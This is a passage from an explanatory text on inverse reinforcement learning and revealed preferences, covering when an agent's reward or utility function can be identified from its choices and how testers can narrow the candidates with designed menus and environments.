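An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more about its values than one that always takes the best action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise their rewards plus a bonus for varying their actions. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities shows how much better one is than the other.

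Their theorem is that for every possible list of state values v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, and the sum is over all possible next states. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy gives nk − n independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The freedom to choose rewards for actions not taken has disappeared, but potential shaping remains.

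Suppose the agent with two rooms tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to switch. If v is 0 for both rooms, the formula gives the same reward for every action. If v is 10 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, it gives 1 for staying in room 1, 10 for leaving it, 0 for staying in room 2 and −9 for leaving it, plus the same constant in each case. The two reward functions explain the coin tossing equally well. The extra precision also depends on the tester knowing λ and the agent following the formula exactly, which real agents may not do.

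### When compatible utility functions disagree

Lazzati and Metelli consider three uses for a compatible utility function of the return: predicting what the agent will do in a new environment, imitating the agent, and assessing how good other policies are by the agent's standards. For each use, they prove that two compatible functions can give very different results, so it matters which one the tester picks.

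Their example for prediction, converted here into euros, involves a choice between two lotteries. Lottery A gives equal chances of 0, 25, 75 and 100 euros. Lottery B gives an even chance of 25 or 75. The agent takes A. The utility scale runs from U(0) = 0 to U(200) = 2, so the expected utility of A minus that of B is

[U(100) − U(25) − U(75)] / 4.

The agent therefore passes with any increasing function U for which U(100) is at least U(25) + U(75). Lottery C now replaces B and gives a 30 per cent chance of 100 euros and otherwise nothing.

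| | U(25) | U(75) | U(100) | Lottery A | Lottery B | Lottery C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.015 | 0.597 |
| U₂ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.597 |

Both functions fit the original choice of A over B. In the new environment, an agent with U₁ takes C, because it values 75 euros hardly more than nothing. An agent with U₂ still chooses A.

This proves that a compatible function can give a wrong prediction, but not that it usually will. C is better than A only if U(25) + U(75) is less than a fifth of U(100). If we fix U(100) and treat all compatible pairs of values for U(25) and U(75) as equally likely, only 4 per cent of them predict C. Some predictions are also the same under every compatible function. For example, an even chance of 0 or 100 euros is always at least as good as lottery B, because this comparison also depends only on whether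 U(100) is at least U(25) + U(75). A tester can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest difference in expected utility between two new options across the feasible set. If both have the same sign, every compatible function predicts the same choice.

Predictions can also go wrong when the probabilities stay the same and the payments change. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the agent chooses an even chance of 0 or 100 euros over a 90 per cent chance of 50 and a 10 per cent chance of 150. Two utility functions compatible with this choice both have U(50) = 0.1 and U(150) = 1.5, but one has U(100) = 0.9 and the other has U(100) = 0.8. After the payments change, the agent must choose between an even chance of 50 or 150 and a 90 per cent chance of 100. The even chance has an expected utility of 0.8 under both functions. The 90 per cent chance of 100 has an expected utility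 of 0.81 under the first function and 0.72 under the second, so a small difference in U(100) reverses the prediction.

In the imitation example, the agent takes a sure 50 euros over a 9 per cent chance of 100. Suppose the tester picks a compatible utility function with U(50) = 0.1 and U(100) = 0.1/0.09, or about 1.11. Both options then have an expected utility of 0.1, so a program that maximises this function might take the 9 per cent chance. If the agent's real utilities are 1.099 for 50 euros and 1.1 for 100, that choice is worth only 0.099 to the agent, 1 less than the sure 50 euros. As Lazzati and Metelli note, a tester who only wants to imitate the agent can avoid the problem by copying its policy directly.

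A simpler example, for assessment, is an agent that takes a sure 200 euros over a sure 100. It could have U(100) = 0.1 or U(100) = 1.1, so two compatible functions can differ by 1 in the value they assign to a policy that earns 100 euros. The difference could be almost 2, the full range of the scale, because U(100) can be any number between 0 and 2.

### Choosing menus to narrow the set

The tester can learn more by offering the agent other choices. Suppose we want to find u(50), with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Each menu offers a sure 50 euros or a chance p of 100 euros. Taking the sure 50 shows that u(50) is at least p, and gambling shows that it is at most p. If the tester always sets p to the middle of the remaining interval, each answer halves it. Here are the first four menus for an invented agent with u(50) = 0.62:

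| Menu | Chance of 100 euros | The agent takes | Remaining interval for u(50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | The sure 50 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | The gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | The gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | The sure 50 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

After ten menus, the interval runs from about 0.619 to 0.620, a width of 1/1,024. Ten evenly spaced menus fixed in advance would leave a width of about 0.09, and ten with random values of p would leave about 0.18 on average.

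Halving is efficient, but one mistaken choice can spoil the result. If the agent gambles by mistake on menu 1, the tester discards the half that contains the true value. The agent then takes the sure 50 on every later menu, and the interval closes in on 0.5. A long run of identical answers is therefore a warning sign, and the tester can check for a mistake by repeating an early menu.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that enough comparisons of this kind identify the entire utility function. Their result holds for any problem with at least three states, two actions and two steps, but the tester must see all the agent's deterministic optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. They do so by finding the probability at which the agent is indifferent between a sure return and a gamble between a higher return and a lower one.

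The proof can't simply offer a gamble between the lowest and highest returns. Both outcomes of the gamble begin with the same action, so they share the first step's reward, and one can't have a return of 0 while the other has the maximum H. Lazzati and Metelli therefore begin with three overlapping gambles:

- a sure 1.5 against a gamble on H or 1
- a sure 1 against a gamble on 1.5 or 0.5
- a sure 0.5 against a gamble on 1 or 0

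If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the chances of the higher return at which the agent is indifferent, then

U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1)

U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃U(1).

These equations determine U(1). For example, if H = 2 and all three chances are one half, then U(1) = 1. One more indifference point then gives the utility of any other return.

No tester can fully meet these requirements, since they involve infinitely many environments. The tester also has to assume that the agent applies the same utility function in all of them. In practice, a finite number of menus confines the utility of each return that matters to a narrow interval, and the tester can leave the rest of the function undetermined.

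### Designing whole environments

Amin and Singh apply the halving method to many states at once. They assume the tester can set the transition probabilities freely and see the agent's complete policy in each environment. To find the best state, the tester divides the states into pairs and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. Each environment halves the number of candidates. The tester finds the worst state in a similar way, then lets the agent choose, in every other state, between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting each state's gamble separately, the tester narrows the possible range of every state's reward at the same time. With 1,000 states, about 30 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1.

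Most testers have less control. In another of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also value another square, y, less than x. Adding walls to the maze can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must have some value. Suppose that γ is 0.8, the agent stays wherever it ends up and the other squares are worth nothing. The reward at y must then be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

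They also tested this approach on simulated mazes with 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings. For testers who can use several mazes, they propose choosing each new one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that this may need more mazes than the best possible plan, but only by a logarithmic factor. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), aims to infer rewards that work on new tasks as well as those already observed.

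For the agents that Cao and colleagues study, two environments can be enough to identify the reward function up to an added constant. If the transition probabilities or discount factors differ sufficiently, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from that constant. For example, the agent in the two rooms tosses coins at γ = 0.9 with either equal rewards or the rewards with v at 10 and 0. At γ = 0.5, an agent with equal rewards still tosses coins, but with the other rewards and λ = 1 it leaves room 1 about 98 per cent of the time and stays in room 2 about as often.

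If the environments are very similar, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to such errors.

### Separating values from biases

All these methods assume that the tester knows how the agent turns its values into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains the agent's biases. Many combinations produce the same policy, including these three for the potter:

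- She wants only to do what her policy prescribes, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants only to avoid doing what her policy prescribes, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.
- She wants nothing, and follows the policy by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude these three, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program for the planner and reward function together. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any such program into a program for the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's values and biases is probably longer,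 because it contains information that the policy doesn't, such as which of the person's choices are mistakes.

Testing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that minimises −U makes the same choices in every environment as one that maximises U.

The tester can rule out such explanations by assumption. If the potter's utility increases with money, she can't be picking the worst option by her own standards, because if she were, she would have sold her vase to the stallholder for 30 euros. This assumption is reasonable for someone with a vase to sell, but the tester hasn't learned it from her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions like this can solve the problem, but they claim that behaviour and a preference for simplicity can't replace them.

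Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network to represent the planner. They still had to assume either that the rewards are known for some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. Lazzati and Metelli add that the approach needs many demonstrations, possibly from several environments.

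Fairly weak assumptions may be enough in practice. A tester might assume that a choice is a mistake if the agent changes it after learning a relevant fact or having more time to think. The previous section's tests for mistaken beliefs and limited computation depend on such assumptions. They would fail for an agent that deliberately acts against its own interests, but there is usually no reason to expect one.

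### Description and mechanism

An agent can behave as if it were maximising a utility function without calculating one. Suppose two programs sell vases for the potter. One looks up its action in a table, where the entry for Monday is to accept the dealer's offer. The other calculates the expected utility of each option under U(g) = 10√g and picks the highest. Both accept 40 euros, so both pass. If the dealer offers only 20, the first program still accepts. The second refuses and sells to the stallholder for 30, which has a utility of 54.8, compared with 44.7 for the dealer's offer.

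New environments can therefore give evidence about the mechanism, but a large enough lookup table could match the second program in every case the tester tries. The tester could also look inside the programs. If changing a stored utility changes a program's choices as the theory predicts, the program is probably using that number as a utility. The tester would still have to interpret the numbers, because a program that stores costs and minimises them can make the same choices as one that stores utilities and maximises them.

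There is a good case for using "values" to mean whatever utility function describes the behaviour. The tester can apply this meaning to people, firms and programs without knowing how any of them work. It also covers agents that have no single set of values inside them, such as a committee that acts as if it were maximising a weighted average of its members' utilities. This description may be all that matters to someone who trades with the committee, since it's hard to see what they would gain by distinguishing two mechanisms that would make the same choices in every possible environment.

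The case for requiring a mechanism is that nobody observes every possible environment. What an agent does in a new one depends on how it makes its choices, so a utility function that merely summarises old choices may not predict new ones. Cao and colleagues cite a similar argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so patterns in past behaviour can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. We also need to know the mechanism to tell whether a choice was a mistake. If the potter accepts 40 euros because she dislikes risk, persuading her to enter the auction would make her worse off by her own standards. If she wants as much money as possible on average but has misjudged the odds, persuading her would help her.

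What a tester needs to know depends on the use:

| Use | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting or copying behaviour in the same environment | The policy, with no utility function |
| Predicting behaviour in a new environment | Agreement among the compatible functions about the new choice, and evidence that the agent will still act on the same function |
| Imitating the agent in a new environment | A policy that does well under every compatible function |
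| Correcting the agent's mistakes | A way to separate its values from its biases |
| Assessing how good an outcome is for the agent | The sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and a reason to treat them as the agent's own values |

Skalse and colleagues consider data sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions that fit the data equally well also give the same answer for that use. For example, a complete list of the optimal policies in one environment is enough to produce an optimal policy there, even though it doesn't determine the reward function. A single observed policy is weaker evidence, because a reward function that fits it may make other policies optimal too, as in the imitation example with the sure 50 euros.

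To imitate the agent in a new environment, the tester can look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across the feasible set of utility functions. If that shortfall is small, the remaining uncertainty does little harm. If it is large, the tester can use the utility functions that cause it to choose which menus to offer next.
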